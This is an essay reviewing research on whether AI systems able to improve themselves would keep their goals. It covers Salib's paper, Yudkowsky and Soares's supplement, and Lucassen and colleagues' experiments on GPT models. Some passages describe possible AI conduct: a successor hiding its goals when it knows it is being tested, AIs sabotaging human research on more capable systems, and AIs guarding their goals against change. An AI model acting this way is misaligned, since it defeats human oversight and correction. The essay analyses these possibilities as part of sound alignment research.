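Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, concludes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reason not to. He applies the usual argument that advanced AI endangers humans to the AI's own position. If people can't be sure that a more capable system will share their goals, an AI can't be sure that a more capable version of itself will share its goals either.

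The AI can't always protect its goal by copying it into its successor. If the goal is "maximize the paperclips that I make", the successor will want to maximize the paperclips that *it* makes, and the two will compete for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself.

Training the successor with the same reward would not be enough either. A system trained to make paperclips may come to value bending metal, which earned it rewards, and a more efficient successor may come to value casting metal instead. The successor would make more paperclips but would fail by the original system's goal. Salib cites an AI that was rewarded in training for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were always scarce in training. When researchers placed the AI where keys were plentiful, it collected all of them, including ones it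 didn't need, before it opened the last chest.

He thinks whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its goals. He expects they will probably come in that order, because most people can understand the risk, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. If it were up to the AIs, self-improvement would then pause at roughly human ability. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, AIs could improve themselves without fearing that risk, but humans would probably be able to solve alignment soon too.

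Competition weakens the argument. Suppose an AI expects an outcome worth 10 by its current goal if it improves and keeps that goal, 2 if it improves and loses the goal, and 6 if it stays as it is. It should stay as it is if the chance of losing the goal is above one half. But if a rival will improve anyway, and staying as it is would then be worth only 1, it should improve however high that chance is. Salib replies that AIs might cooperate more easily than humans because there may be few of them and they might be able to read one another's code. They might also sabotage human research on more capable systems. But he admits that reading another system's code well enough to know its plans may be hard. And one AI that doesn't care about preserving its goals could be enough to make that cooperation fail.

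An AI might also try to improve gradually and check its goals after each step. This would work best if the original kept control and could cancel any step. If the improved version does the checking, it may approve changes that the original would have rejected. In a shorter version of his paper, Salib adds that a successor whose goals had changed would not want to change back. He doubts that the AI could stop just before its goals drifted unless it could already read them directly from its code. The result of Tětek and colleagues is another reason for caution, since each step might involve a small error of the kind that can grow.

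Testing successors before giving them any power would catch some failures. But no test in which keys were scarce would have revealed that the AI wanted keys for their own sake. A successor that understood it was being tested might also hide what it wanted. The original would need tests unlike anything in training and would need to know which differences mattered.

The best reply is probably that some improvements carry little risk. For example, an AI could replace a routine with a faster one that it had proved gives the same outputs. Salib discusses a similar case in which an AI only speeds up its hardware. He answers that this might require visible projects such as building a chip factory, and that much greater speed could itself change the AI's priorities. A modest gain seems much less likely to change them, so his argument is stronger against retraining or building a new mind than against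 self-improvement in general. An AI could also work on alignment first and improve itself afterwards, as he expects, so its caution might only delay the change.

Humans can train more capable systems whether or not existing ones would choose to improve, and they already use AI systems to help. Salib's argument also applies only to an AI that recognizes the danger and judges successors by its current goals. An AI that wanted to act on the goals it would hold after reflection would have to decide whether it trusted the improvement as a way of reaching those goals. If it did, it might welcome a change that an AI guided by its current goals would avoid.

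### Reflection in a mind unlike ours

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs that can improve themselves to do so, but they doubt that people will like the results. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would use its current preferences to decide what to correct, so even a clever AI that noticed its goals were not what its designers intended would not necessarily change them. Similarly, people who know that natural selection shaped them to spread their genes rarely respond by spending all their time donating sperm or eggs.

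One example is an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. Like the paperclip maximizer, it would correct its mistaken predictions but keep its goal. It has no more reason to regard that goal as a defect than a parent has to regard her love for her daughter as one.

They also think reflection could remove traits that humans would want an AI to keep. An AI might begin with an impulse of curiosity, which is a rough substitute for calculating the value of information. Humans have come to value curiosity for its own sake, but an AI that didn't could replace the impulse with the calculation and lose nothing it cared about.

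Yudkowsky and Soares don't think humans reflect as tidily as decision theory describes. People can grow attached to things they first valued only as means, such as the drive to a familiar shop. Some have changed their minds about slavery and begun to care about people they had ignored. Some people Yudkowsky and Soares know trace their outlook on life to a single thought that they had at about age six and might easily never have had. An AI's reflection could also depend on accidents, though probably different ones.

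The cheesecake example fits an AI with one settled goal, while the others fit a mind whose goals are still forming. Together they give good reason to doubt that intelligence alone would lead an AI to human goals, but less evidence about how far a particular AI's goals would depart from ours. A system that learned from human writing might pick up some human habits of reflection along with human knowledge, and the examples don't show how many of those habits would survive once it could edit itself.

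### Early tests on language models

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for early signs of goal changes in language models. They worried that an AI might behave well only because it never examined its highest goals. To carry out long projects, it would have to learn to reconsider plans that were not working. If it learned to do this very generally, it might also reconsider a goal its designers had relied on, and drop it.

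Their first experiment tested how two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, decide to abandon a method. They gave the models quadratic equations that had no simple factors and told them to begin by factoring, so that the models would have to switch to the quadratic formula. They then cut the solutions off at many points and asked the model that had written each one whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became much more likely to answer yes shortly before the point where it had switched. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. But the results varied considerably with the wording of the question, and the researchers had no clear way to choose a wording.

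They also had four models choose repeatedly among three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but none reliably settled on the best lever, and the three versions of GPT-4 showed no consistent ranking.

In the experiment closest to the subject of goals, Lucassen and colleagues drew 50 random sets of six cards from the card game Dominion and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card in each pair they preferred. They then looked for circular preferences, the kind that a money pump exploits, and asked the models whether to remove them. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and always chose to remove them, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes chose to keep them.

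Lucassen and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that more capable models are more likely to revise unstable preferences when they examine them. But the experiment compared only two models, both now superseded, and they only described the changes they would make. A player wants a Dominion card because it helps her win, so when GPT-4 removed a cycle, it may have been correcting a mistake about means, as the petrol drinker does when she reads the label. It might have treated something it wanted for its own sake quite differently.
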